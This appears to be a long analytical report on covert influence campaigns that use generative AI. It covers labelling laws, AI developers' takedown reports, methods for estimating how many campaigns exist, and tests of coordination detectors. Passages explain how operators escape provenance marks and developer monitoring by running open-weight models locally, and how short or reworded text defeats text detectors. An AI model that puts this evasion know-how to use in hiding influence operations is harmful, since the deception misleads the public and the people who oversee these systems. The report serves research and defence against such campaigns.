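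By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice, which describes how to comply. Indicator counted 82 signatories of the part in which AI companies agree to build a detector.

The US has no federal law specifically on AI in political ads. Solender counts four states that prohibit certain AI deepfakes in political ads and 27 more that require some disclosure. Greenwood counts 30 states with a disclosure rule. The counts may differ because some laws both ban certain deepfakes and require labels. The law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* gives New Mexico and Mississippi as examples of states that require a clear written or spoken disclaimer.

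| Rule | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Companies that provide generative AI | Machine-readable marks on output, from 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December for older ones |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Whoever uses the AI | Disclosure of deepfakes and some public-interest text, from 2 August 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | AI providers with at least 1 million users | A public detector for their own output, from 2 August 2026 |
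| New York's synthetic performer law | Mostly whoever makes the ad | A label on ads with AI-generated performers, from 9 June 2026 |
| State laws on political deepfakes | Mostly the political advertiser | A disclaimer in about 30 states; four states ban some uses |

Most of these laws require the advertiser, not the platform that shows the ad, to inform viewers. That makes sense for a furniture shop, which has an address and can pay a fine, but it works much less well for an advertiser using a false name.

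In the Harbour Families case, the marketing firm is the deployer. Its picture of an anxious family on the quay probably counts as a deepfake if viewers would recognise the real port, even though the family doesn't exist. The logo almost certainly doesn't count. An article against the gas terminal would need a label unless somebody had reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility, and outsiders can't check whether anybody did. If the firm ignores these rules, a regulator can't enforce them until it finds out that the firm exists.

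The provider's duty to mark AI-generated files is more promising, because it falls on a company that regulators can find. If the firm made its picture with a well-known service, the file should now carry a mark from the start, even if the firm doesn't declare that it used AI. But the mark may be lost before anyone checks the file, and there won't be one if the firm used a tool whose maker ignored the law.

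### How much an AI flag tells an investigator

Even if all of this worked, and a library flagged every ad that used AI and no others, an investigator would still have to decide what a flag meant. Suppose a library holds 100,000 ads, 100 of which belong to covert campaigns, and that 80 percent of the covert ads and 9 percent of the ordinary ones use AI. The 9 percent is close to Resemble's figure. The other numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how many ads belong to covert campaigns.

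| | Flagged as AI | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert campaign | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Ordinary advertiser | 8,991 | 90,909 | 99,900 |
| Total | 9,071 | 90,929 | 100,000 |

The chance that a flagged ad belongs to a covert campaign is 80 / 9,071, or about 0.9 percent. The flag makes a covert campaign almost nine times as likely, but an investigator who opened flagged ads at random would still look at about 113 for each covert one, because the rest come from ordinary advertisers. Detector errors would raise that number.

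The result depends on how much more often covert advertisers use AI than everyone else, and that difference is likely to shrink. If 40 percent of ordinary ads used AI, the library would flag 39,960 of them, and the chance that a flagged ad was covert would fall to 0.2 percent. Ordinary use is growing fast. Spending on AI-made political ads in the US went from almost nothing to $137 million in one election cycle.

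An AI flag is more useful when an investigator has other evidence. Suppose that half of covert ads and 1 percent of ordinary ads name a payer who appears in no business register. If these rates are the same for ads with and without AI, 40 covert ads and about 90 ordinary ones have both the flag and an untraceable payer. An ad with both then has a 40 in 130 chance, or about 31 percent, of belonging to a covert campaign, compared with about 5 percent for an ad known only to have an untraceable payer.

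That calculation overstates how well the method works, because scammers also use AI and false names. In the networks that ProPublica exposed, advertisers combined imitations of politicians' voices with payer details that couldn't be traced to anyone. Ads like these would raise the number of ordinary matches well above 90. A person would still have to read the remaining ads and separate those selling fake health insurance from those run by fake residents' groups.

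A label that the advertiser chose to add is reliable evidence of AI use, since few people would falsely admit to it. But if covert advertisers never declare AI use and some ordinary ones do, a declared label makes a covert campaign less likely. A mark added by an AI company is better evidence, because the advertiser didn't choose to add it, and it can also identify the tool. If several supposedly unrelated pages used the same uncommon tool, that would be worth following up.

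This partly supports the sceptics, who doubt that it matters much whether a campaign used AI. The AI flag is a weak clue for finding campaigns and works only in combination with better ones. But knowing whether a campaign used AI matters more after somebody has identified it by other means, because a reliable record of AI use, which no ad library provides, would show how operators' methods are changing.

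### Why written text leaves the least trace

The Wesleyan and Resemble counts mostly cover visual content. Wesleyan's staff looked for AI visuals, and Resemble scanned images and videos, with sound in one small part of the study. Meta's declaration rule covers realistic images, video and audio. An ad with chatbot-written text would normally not appear in any of these figures.

Yet writing is one of the most common uses of AI. Greenwood reports that political professionals use it to draft scripts and fundraising emails, and that 83 percent of those surveyed by their trade association said they used AI tools for work at least once a week, up from 59 percent the year before. A library that flagged all AI-assisted text might soon flag most of its political ads.

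An image file can carry metadata, but Harbour Families' comments are a few sentences pasted into a box, with no metadata attached. Article 50(2) also requires providers to mark text, but only as far as is technically feasible, allowing for the limits of each type of content. An AI company can build a statistical pattern into its model's choice of words. Short comments leave little room for such a pattern, and ordinary editing and translation weaken it.

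Text detectors can use only the words. In June 2026 Indicator reported that the detector Pangram often misclassified AI text that rhymed. Mistaking human writing for AI text would do more harm here. An investigator who ran a detector over every comment about the gas terminal would wrongly label some real residents as fake. Many real residents now use a chatbot to tidy up their writing, so even a correct result would not show that the person behind the comment was invented.

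Operators sometimes give themselves away, as with the "Svetofor coalition", but such a slip does not identify a particular AI model. The clearest proof that AI wrote a text is usually in the developer's own logs, which outsiders learn about only if the company publishes.

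## What do takedown reports show, and what do they leave out?

AI developers publish extracts from those logs a few cases at a time. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). How far anyone can generalise from those 30 depends on how OpenAI finds cases in its logs and selects which to report.

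### From a lead to a published case

Takedown reports cover only operations that someone has noticed. Sometimes another company provides the lead, as Meta did for OpenAI's investigation of "No Bell", an operation that planted pro-Russian articles on African news sites. In other cases, OpenAI's investigators start from suspicious posts, as they did with the International Burke Institute.

Investigators then look for other accounts the same people run, and search the open web for text the model produced. They have the original wording, so they can find exact matches that nobody else would know to look for. In a case OpenAI calls "Fish Food", they matched one user's batches of comments to posts by a range of X and Telegram accounts, none of which declared a link to Rybar, the Russian media network the user worked with.

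OpenAI usually attributes a campaign to a country but not to a group. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the company blamed no specific group for the Russian campaign in Latin America. It did see signs of a connection to Politology, reportedly a successor to the Wagner Group's influence business. One sign was that the operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation, according to Johnson. That is weak evidence by itself, because people look up their rivals as well as their employers.

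The company then bans the accounts. Meta removes each network as a whole, which it says makes it harder for the operators to return. Removal also takes the posts out of public view, so unless somebody saved them, the company's report becomes the main source of information about them.

The company that issues a takedown report chooses what to include in it. OpenAI counted almost 100 articles that the Iranian campaign had placed in about a dozen outlets, but it did not name the outlets. According to Bot Mutiny, NPR named two: Middle East Monitor, which is based in the UK, and the community section of Daily Kos, where staff do not review posts before they appear.

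### Who still publishes

Meta used to publish its threat reports every quarter. Its list shows reports in December 2024, February 2025 and May 2025, then nothing in the regular series until December 2025, when one report covered two quarters. Meta now publishes twice a year. Despite its title, the *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) came out in August and mainly covers the first half of the year.

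Google has kept to its quarterly schedule, but its entries are very short. Its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) reports that in April the company closed 110 Chile-linked YouTube channels that had criticised one candidate in Colombia's presidential election and supported another. The entry names neither the candidates nor the channels. Some entries in the *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) do not link the campaign to any country.

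TikTok announced in May 2024 that it would report influence campaigns separately from its other removals, according to The Boston Globe (2024). TikTok (2025) was still referring to monthly disclosures in September 2025. Microsoft has covered influence campaigns in its yearly Digital Defense Report and in occasional reports around elections. Twitter released whole archives of posts by state-backed networks, which let researchers check its work. The releases ended after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022.

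| Company | Schedule | Detail for each campaign |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Influence cases in February, June, August and October 2026 | Descriptions of prompts, screenshots, usually a rating of reach |
| Anthropic | Irregular | Selected case studies |
| Google | Quarterly | A sentence or two, with a count of channels |
| Meta | Twice a year | Long case studies of some networks, plus technical indicators on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data |
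| TikTok | Monthly, as of September 2025 | Short entries |

Supporters of legally required access predicted that companies would publish less once publishing no longer suited them. Meta and Twitter fit that prediction, but OpenAI, which had published four times by October, does not.

Totals are hard to use even where a company gives them. Meta cites a figure of 200 networks for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, but elsewhere on its site the same figure also covers cyber espionage, mass reporting and brigading (organised pile-ons). An outside tally, the *CIB & ATP Enforcement Intelligence Dashboard*, counts 214 operations from 71 Meta reports up to the end of 2025, and it also mixes influence campaigns with other threats.

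### A Chinese operator's status reports

In mid-October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. It refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without its help.

The user had also pasted in updates on a much larger programme called "cyber special operations". According to these updates, 300 people worked on it in one province, other provinces had similar teams, and the work covered more than 300 foreign platforms. The updates mentioned over 100 tactics, such as filing false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended. The user wrote that operators had once posed as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident. No single platform's data could have revealed all this, since the posts were spread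 over hundreds of sites and some of the pressure happened offline.

OpenAI checked what it could against the open web, and anyone can repeat those checks. The status report mentioned an unusual Japanese hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", and investigators found it on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October, next to memes attacking Takaichi. Another update described a site called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that published dissidents' personal details. The same phrase was the logo of a site that OpenAI had tied in 2024 to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese network. A third update claimed that operators had spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America had reported in 2023 that such a hoax was circulating. The only evidence that operators impersonated immigration officials is the user's own account.

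The campaign against Takaichi reached almost nobody. As of late November, no video of her on a YouTube channel that OpenAI linked to the campaign had more than four views. The user also reported low engagement for the wider programme. One unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (0.3 percent) had drawn over 300 shares or comments. Someone reporting to a superior has good reason to exaggerate, so such low figures are fairly credible. But the user also wrote that platforms had removed almost 200 of the anti-Takaichi accounts within days, so OpenAI's investigators were probably counting views only on what was left.

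### Two campaigns about American technology

OpenAI's June report covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts from China. Users in the first group wrote comments in the voices of ordinary Americans who blamed AI data centres for their electricity bills. These users probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. Users in the second group made cartoons criticising US tariffs and technology policy, and told the model to draw Donald Trump but leave out Xi Jinping. That instruction was in the logs but not visible to people who saw the cartoons on X, who would have learned only that somebody disliked Trump's policies.

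The posts got little or no visible engagement, and OpenAI put both campaigns in Category One, the lowest level of the Breakout Scale. Outsiders could search for the wording in the screenshots, but X had already suspended some of the accounts on its own initiative.

OpenAI also connected the second group to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data. None of those accounts seemed to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI based the connection on their public behaviour. The accounts were created in late 2025, reposted and replied to the group's posts, and in one case quoted the same tweet as the group within a few hours. That is reasonable evidence, but OpenAI was judging accounts that had attacked it. It also depends on data centres and was writing about people who campaign against them. OpenAI calls the debate over data centres legitimate and found no sign that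 the campaigns had shifted opinion. It published a 14-page report on two campaigns with almost no audience, largely because of their subject.

### A fake institute that outsiders could check

The Burke Institute (IBI) was easier to check because its website was public. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that the site listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, and "None of them had ever heard of IBI." An editor who received an article from the institute could have found this out by emailing those experts.

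The logs also showed the Russian prompts and the orders to hide them. Without that evidence, the site could have passed for an ordinary fraud by people who wanted to look important. Even with the logs, OpenAI could not determine how a handful of real people in Israel, who may have represented the institute at conferences, were connected to the operators in Russia.

Posts promoting the institute typically got few views. The operators' Telegram channels did better, with about 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the campaign at the lower end of Category Three, which means it had spread over several platforms and shown some signs of reaching real people.

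Several other publications covered the case, but not all of them are independent evidence. OECD's *OpenAI Blocks Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used for Disinformation Campaign* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, restates OpenAI's finding. *Le Monde* published its own investigation on the same day as OpenAI, according to the references in Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Exposes Russian Influence Campaign Behind Fake Think Tank* (2026), so the two had probably been in touch and may not have found the campaign independently.

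### The campaigns that reached the news

Before October 2026, outsiders had seen parts of the Russian campaign in Latin America. In March, Lupa Media's fact-checkers reported on a TikTok video that falsely claimed Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit its citizens to fight for Ukraine. In May, Bolivia's government denied that it was about to cut off water to La Paz, a rumour spread through a fake recording of a water company employee. According to the operators, they also emailed schools in Peru that month from an address that appeared to belong to Lima's education authority. The email told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. Stories followed in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

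The operators' own paperwork connected these incidents. They mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to make campaign material. Because the paperwork covered pay, hiring and firing at the Social Research Center, a self-described research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America, OpenAI concluded that the Russians ran the centre. Its local employees apparently did not know this and did their research in good faith. Checks for plagiarism or AI text would have exposed the Burke Institute but found little on the centre's site, because most of what it published was its employees' original work.

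The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warns that their claims cannot be taken at face value. A fact-check or an official denial shows that a rumour was circulating, but not who started it. This uncertainty weakens the case for the rating of 5, the highest OpenAI has given, because the rating depends on how many of these events were really part of the campaign.

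The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to refine long articles about the conflict between the US and Iran, and to write to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. Their articles appeared from July 2025 to October 2026. Antoniuk reports that one outlet that ran them had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but the articles themselves often drew few comments or shares. This is probably the easiest of the 2026 cases to check, since the articles were public, with bylines, for more than a year. But a reader would need the seven names or the outlets to find them, and OpenAI left out at least the outlets.

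### What the ratings measure

OpenAI described eight campaigns with a rating in its February, June, August and October reports.

| Report | Campaign | Rating out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| February | Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina ("Trolling Stone") | Low 4 |
| February | Pro-Russian articles in Africa ("No Bell") | Low 4 |
| February | Content for the Rybar network ("Fish Food") | High 3 |
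| June | Electricity prices and data centres | 1 |
| June | US tariffs and technology policy | 1 |
| August | International Burke Institute | Low 3 |
| October | Russian campaign in Latin America | 5 |
| October | Iranian campaign | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |

Johnson's description of OpenAI's cases as rarely scoring above 1 or 2 fits the earlier years better than 2026. Before October, four of the year's six rated campaigns had scored 3 or more, so the sceptics' argument that these campaigns rarely succeed had begun to weaken months before the Russian case.

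However, a higher rating does not necessarily mean a larger audience. Category Four means that a story has spread to mainstream media. The African campaign qualified because news sites printed its articles, although its largest Facebook Page had only about 3,000 followers. Rybar stayed in Category Three, even though its main Telegram channel had about 1.4 million subscribers, because OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet repeat its material. The scale measures what kind of barrier a campaign got past, so an average rating would not show how many people the campaigns reached.

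### What the reports leave out

The most important omission from OpenAI's reports, as from Anthropic's, is the total number of suspected campaigns the company investigated. Readers don't know how many it dropped, or confirmed and never described.

Readers of these reports also know little about how companies search for campaigns. Meta acknowledges, when discussing hackers who misuse its AI, that "what we observe is shaped by where and how we look", and the same is true of influence campaigns. Operators in Russia and China have to reach ChatGPT through VPNs and often prompt in one language while asking for text in another, which gives investigators two useful clues. An employee of an American public relations firm who used ChatGPT to write comments for a fake grassroots group would leave neither clue, and the prompts would look like ordinary marketing.

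This could explain why all the campaigns in the table have links to Russia, China or Iran. The platforms' lists are more varied. Meta's August report includes networks from France, Spain, Bulgaria, Israel and Ukraine, and most of the operations that TikTok had reported by May 2024 came from the country they targeted. OpenAI has also exposed operations from other countries, including an Israeli one in 2024. Russia, China and Iran do run many campaigns, but the table isn't a reliable ranking of the countries that use AI most.

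Takedown reports rarely include full lists of accounts and posts. Meta shares some technical indicators, such as web addresses, with other researchers. Google gives only the number of channels it removed, and OpenAI usually prints a selection of screenshots. Full lists would let outsiders check a company's work, and researchers also use them to train software that looks for coordination.

The companies rarely publish error rates. Le Pochat and colleagues could check Facebook's political flags because the ads were public, but nobody outside OpenAI can check its bans, because the evidence consists of private chats. Figures on how many banned users appealed and how many got their accounts back would help. The published cases are probably correct, since a company has good reason to publish its strongest ones, but for the same reason they are a poor guide to how often the company is wrong in other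 cases.

### Campaigns that no developer can see

OpenAI noted in October 2025 that it was increasingly finding people who used several companies' models. The user in the African case, for example, used ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini, then returned to ChatGPT to edit what seemed to be a Gemini picture. Each company may therefore underestimate how much AI such a campaign used.

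Open-weight models leave a larger gap in takedown reports because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them on their own computers, without sending prompts to anyone else. The Chinese user's status reports described running models this way as normal practice, and one claimed that teams in the user's province had experimented with two Chinese language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this, but none of the anti-Takaichi material it found online seemed to come from its own models. One account on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had marked four of its five cartoons as AI-generated.

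OpenAI learned about these models only because a user asked for help wording a report. If that user had polished the text on a local model too, OpenAI would have had no case to publish. Harbour Families, the invented residents' group, could also go largely undetected. If the marketing firm wrote every comment about the gas terminal with a model on its own computers and used ChatGPT only for a progress report to its client, OpenAI would see the progress report but none of the comments.

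Operators who care most about secrecy have the strongest reason to switch to local models, so developers' reports may increasingly describe careless operators. But the switch is far from complete. In the June case, for example, Chinese operators used an American model to attack American technology, and OpenAI could not say why.

Platforms can still catch these campaigns. Meta designs its detection around behaviour and technical signals, which do not depend on how convincing the text is or which model wrote it. But a platform that removes a network this way may not know whether a local model, a commercial chatbot or a person wrote the text, so the public record of the campaign might omit any use of AI.

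### Has AI added little?

OpenAI has suggested from the start that AI matters less than distribution. When it published its first influence cases in May 2024, its investigator Ben Nimmo told reporters that AI helped with volume and translation but did not solve the main problem of getting material in front of people credibly, according to Michigan Public (2024). In October 2026, OpenAI wrote that the two latest campaigns it described closely resembled complex operations from before AI, and that AI had merely made "some of the workflows easier".

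"Fish Food" describes a user who generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Investigators found six of them, each posted by a different X account. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Since one prompt produced all the tweets, the difference in followers probably explains the difference in views.

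That is a good argument that followers matter, but it can't show how much AI matters, because AI wrote all six tweets. To measure AI's effect, the investigators would have needed tweets on the same subject, written by people and posted by the same accounts.

The cases may also make AI look less useful than it is, for two reasons. First, OpenAI measured reach only up to the point when it stopped a campaign, and some had barely started. It thought the Burke Institute mattered less for its audience than for the infrastructure its operators had built, which they could have expanded later. Second, views and shares don't measure some kinds of harm. If the Chinese operators really filed thousands of false complaints against a dissident, success would mean that X restricted his account, and X had restricted it when OpenAI looked.

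Independent evidence suggests that AI mainly lowers costs. *Cheap Tricks*, a report by the social network analysis company Graphika, found that AI had made campaigns easier and cheaper to create and allowed them to grow quickly. Some campaigns relied on mass-produced, low-quality material and got minimal engagement, judging by public figures. Graphika's examples include "Bad Grammar", a campaign that OpenAI had exposed and named, so its sample is not fully independent.

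*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the missing comparison by studying a news site with ties to Russia before and after it began to use generative AI. Afterwards the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and people in a survey experiment found the newer articles about as persuasive as the older ones. The researchers discovered the use of AI themselves, so no company chose the case, but the study covers only one site.

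The Social Design Agency's leaked files support Nimmo's point about distribution. No matter how quickly the firm could produce cartoons for Doppelganger, it had to pay Meta to show them to anyone.

For a campaign that relies on fake accounts with no followers, the sceptics are largely right that better text changes little. The Iranian case is different because the operators placed articles in real outlets, where the text had to convince editors. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who co-wrote *Generative propaganda*, told NPR that AI had helped the operators write English that seemed authentic enough to publish. A skilled human writer could have done the same at a higher price. This evidence doesn't show how AI has affected campaigns that nobody caught.

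### Estimating how many campaigns there are

A researcher could try to estimate the total number of influence campaigns by capture-recapture, using two lists made by separate teams. Ecologists use this method when they can't count all the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. The share of marked fish in the second catch shows roughly what share of the lake's fish they caught the first time.

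Suppose that in one year a company finds 40 networks, outside researchers find 30, and 12 networks are on both lists. The company found 12 of the outsiders' 30, or 40 percent. If it found the same share of all networks, its 40 are 40 percent of the total:

Total = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 58 different networks (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 of the estimated 100 would be on neither. This estimate is rough because only 12 networks appear on both lists. A standard calculation puts the plausible range for the total at about 65 to 130.

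The calculation assumes that the two teams found their networks independently, but in practice they often don't. Meta gave OpenAI the lead on the African campaign, Anthropic began one investigation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, and journalists sometimes see a company's findings before publication. Suppose the company found four of the 12 shared networks only because outsiders tipped it off. Without the tips, it would have found 36 networks, the overlap would have been eight, and the estimate would have been (36 × 30) / 8 = 135. The shared leads made the total look smaller than it was, because the overlap they added was not evidence of how many networks the teams had missed.

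Differences between the networks can distort the estimate more, even if the teams never speak to each other. Suppose there are 200 networks, 50 careless and 150 careful. The company finds 30 of the careless ones and 10 of the careful ones, while the outsiders find 20 and 10. The expected overlap is 12 among the careless networks (30 × 20 / 50) and less than one among the careful ones (10 × 10 / 150). The lists would be nearly the same as in the first example, and the formula would give about 95, less than half the real number.

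A network that runs only open-weight models locally can never appear on an AI developer's list, but the estimate would still be about right if outsiders were as likely to find that network as any other. The estimate would be too low if such networks were also better at hiding from outsiders, which seems likely if they chose local models out of caution. It would be too high if outsiders deliberately looked where the developer did not, because that would shrink the overlap.

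The estimate depends on deciding which networks appear on both lists, and company reports make that difficult. Spamouflage and Dragonbridge are two names for one Chinese network, and OpenAI prefers to make up its own names. Missing three of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 100 to 133, and wrongly matching three pairs of different networks would lower it to 80.

Sometimes even the company can't tell whether two campaigns belong to the same operation. In June OpenAI saw an account from the tariff campaign share images with an operation it had exposed the year before, but decided that this was not enough to connect them. Meta reports that the people behind Doppelganger, after years of pressure, have added smaller, separate campaigns aimed at Armenia, Moldova and the US. A researcher could count these as one network or several.

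Shared names would help a little, but lists of accounts, web domains and phone numbers would help much more, because two teams could compare them directly. For example, a researcher who found a cluster of Chilean YouTube channels about the Colombian election could not tell from Google's bulletin whether they were among the 110 that Google closed.

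## Can coordination be seen in public data?

The outside researchers in that calculation would need a way to find networks without a company's help. They can see only what accounts do in public, so most look for accounts that behave too much alike.

### How researchers measure similarity

Many studies follow a method that Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) set out in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. They assume that people who don't know each other act more or less independently, so a surprising resemblance suggests coordination. The method works like this:

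1. Choose a trace that accounts leave behind, such as links, hashtags, reposts, wording or posting times.
2. List what each account produced, and leave out accounts with too little activity to judge.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Keep only the pairs with unusually high scores.
5. Group the accounts that the remaining pairs connect.

The usual measure in step 3 is cosine similarity. It treats each account as a list of numbers with one position per link, where the number shows how often the account shared that link. For accounts *a* and *b*:

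Similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

If no account shared a link more than once, the score for accounts a and b is the number of links they have in common divided by √(a's links × b's links). Two accounts that each shared 10 links, 8 of them the same, score 8 / √(10 × 10) = 0.8. If they had only one link in common, they would score 0.1.

Popular links can make unrelated accounts look connected, so researchers usually give them less weight. Suppose the eight links the two accounts have in common are news stories that thousands of people shared, and each counts for 0.2 instead of 1. The score falls to (8 × 0.2²) / (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 1²) = 0.32 / 2.32, or about 0.14. If the eight links led to an obscure website, they would keep their full weight and the score would stay high.

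The cut-off in step 4 is a judgement. Pacheco and colleagues kept the top 0.5 percent of pairs when they compared reposts, while Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) kept only one in 100,000 in *Israel-Hamas War on X*. A strict cut-off protects innocent users but misses weaker links. The minimum activity in step 2 can also exclude coordinated accounts. Pacheco's team ignored accounts with fewer than ten reposts, so the software would never compare the fake supporters of Harbour Families, the invented residents' group, if each reposted only three things about the gas terminal.

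The same method works with less obvious traces. In 2017, for example, 23 Twitter accounts took turns using one username within five days, perhaps to keep a notorious persona active. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) looks for accounts that repost the same source within 10 seconds.

### Tests against accounts that Twitter removed

Researchers can test these methods on Twitter's archive of state-backed accounts by mixing the removed accounts with ordinary ones and checking whether the software can tell them apart. They usually report the AUC, which is the chance that the software ranks a random campaign account above a random ordinary one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

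Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, ran such a test on 49 million tweets from campaigns in six countries or groups of countries. With the strict cut-offs of earlier studies, single traces scored between 0.47 and 0.61, little better than guessing. Cut-offs tuned to the lists raised the range to 0.52–0.72. Ranking accounts by how many others they resembled, directly and through their neighbours, worked better than ranking them by how closely they matched any one account. With all five traces in a single network, this approach scored 0.83 on average.

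The traces needed combining because campaigns operate in different ways. The table shows the share of campaign accounts that appeared in each similarity network, which is the largest share a detector could find using that network alone.

| Campaigns from | Same reposts | Same links | Same hashtag sequences | Similar text | All five traces combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 58% | 77% | 17% | 32% | 84% |
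| Cuba | 94% | 44% | 82% | 73% | 97% |
| Egypt and UAE | 76% | 89% | 70% | 81% | 96% |
| Iran | 62% | 61% | 25% | 64% | 87% |
| Russia | 59% | 94% | 60% | 90% | 97% |
| Venezuela | 85% | 91% | 38% | 77% | 96% |

(The fifth trace, rapid reposting, reached 71 percent in Cuba but only 11 percent in Egypt and the UAE.)

The team also trained a machine-learning model on the lists. On data from all the countries combined, it had a precision of 95 percent and a recall of 70 percent. Campaign accounts made up about 6 percent of the accounts in the data, so these figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about 0.2 percent of ordinary accounts. On a whole platform, the share of campaign accounts is probably much lower. Among a million accounts of which 1,000 belonged to campaigns, the same error rates would produce 700 correct flags and about 2,200 wrong ones, a precision of about 24 percent.

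A later paper, *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026), got weaker results when it examined 26 campaigns from the same archive one at a time, without training on the lists. Shared hashtags, links, reposted tweets, reposted users and posting times gave a median AUC of only 0.56. Adding the name of the app that posted each tweet raised it to 0.64.

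Several differences could explain the gap between 0.83 and 0.56. Luceri's team merged campaigns from the same country, while Pote's data included campaigns with as few as four accounts, which leave little to compare. Luceri's team also chose its best settings knowing which accounts belonged to campaigns. Pote's team tried ranking accounts by their number of connections too, but the ranking was not very informative because nearly every account in their data was connected to every other. An investigator facing a new campaign is in a position closer to that of Pote's team, without a list of known campaign accounts to learn from.

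### Why the lists make a biased test

Even these scores may be too high, because the lists contain only accounts that Twitter caught. Luceri and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company knows how it identified them. If Twitter caught accounts partly because they posted alike, a detector that looks for similar posting will do well on the lists, and campaigns that both Twitter and the detector missed will not lower its score.

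The ordinary accounts used for comparison can also mislead detection software. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) describes 303,000 such accounts, gathered for comparison with the 26 campaigns. Each had used the same hashtags as a campaign on the same day. The researchers collected up to 100 posts from each ordinary account, but they had every post from the campaign accounts, sometimes over many years. Software trained on this data could therefore learn to separate long histories from short ones and appear to have learned to recognize propaganda.

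Some of the "ordinary" accounts may not be ordinary, either. Seckin and colleagues give the example of a campaign that used the hashtag #crypto. The comparison group might then include spammers who were promoting a cryptocurrency together, and a detector that correctly flagged them would be scored as wrong. This error makes detectors look worse than they are, so not all the biases inflate their scores.

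The lists are also old. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) trains simulated campaigns and detectors against each other, a sensible way to prepare for operators who adapt. But its real examples come from 20 campaigns that Twitter disclosed between October 2018 and February 2021, well before ChatGPT. A good score on them doesn't show that a detector would find a campaign with chatbot-written comments.

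### Fans, activists and news outlets

People who aren't hiding anything also act together. Pacheco and colleagues note that share buttons on news sites lead thousands of strangers to post the same sentence. In their data from October 2018, the largest group in one day's tweets had 404 accounts, all posting through an app that messaged President Trump whenever somebody died from gun violence.

Elmas and colleagues searched 4.5 million tweets about the Israel-Hamas war, nearly all from October to December 2023, and found 11 such groups with 541 accounts in total. One group reposted calls for peace from accounts linked to the Ahmadiyya, a Muslim community. Another copied a request for Starlink internet access in Gaza during a communications blackout. A third tweeted an American Quaker lobbying organisation's appeal for restraint. Treating all 11 groups as influence campaigns would mostly have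 meant accusing believers and activists.

The researchers checked the 191 posts that at least five accounts in the same group had reposted. Twelve were misleading, and they came from only three groups. One of these mostly reposted an Indian fact-checking organisation, whose posts included real corrections as well as a false claim that a video showed scenes of dead bodies staged by Al Jazeera in Gaza. The video was from a 2013 student protest in Egypt. Hostile language did not help identify the misleading groups. The group with the highest toxicity scores had no misleading posts among the 191, while the group that reposted the fact-checker was less toxic than ordinary users.

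Checking claims doesn't show who is behind the accounts, though, because operators of fake accounts and sincere believers can both spread true or false stories. The accounts that copied the Quaker appeal had almost no other original tweets and reposted heavily, so somebody may have used a network of bots to promote a genuine campaign. The researchers could not confirm this from the tweets.

*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) distinguishes coordination from inauthenticity. Authentic activists can coordinate, and a person can run a single fake account alone. According to the paper, software has detected coordination well but has had limited success in telling whether it is authentic. The platforms' rule requires both coordination and inauthenticity, so a cluster in public data can show coordination at most, which is not enough to establish a violation.

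### What AI-written text does to the traces

The Regulatory Review argues that AI removes an advantage investigators used to have. This is easiest to test when researchers know exactly which accounts belong to a campaign. For *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) took 1.07 million messages posted in the spring and summer of 2025 on 195 public Telegram channels, mostly news and commentary. They used a language model to write campaigns about invented subjects, such as a fictitious relief group that diverted aid convoys. They added these campaigns to their copy of the data, without posting anything on Telegram, so they knew which accounts belonged to each one.

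Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 fake channels. Every channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover and, in most versions, four that pushed the campaign's message. The researchers then ran five detectors over the mixture, with these AUC scores:

| What the detector compares | Where it worked | Where it did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts: 1.00 | Reworded posts: 0.36–0.53 |
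| Links | Posts with a shared link: 1.00 | Posts without one: no useful signal |
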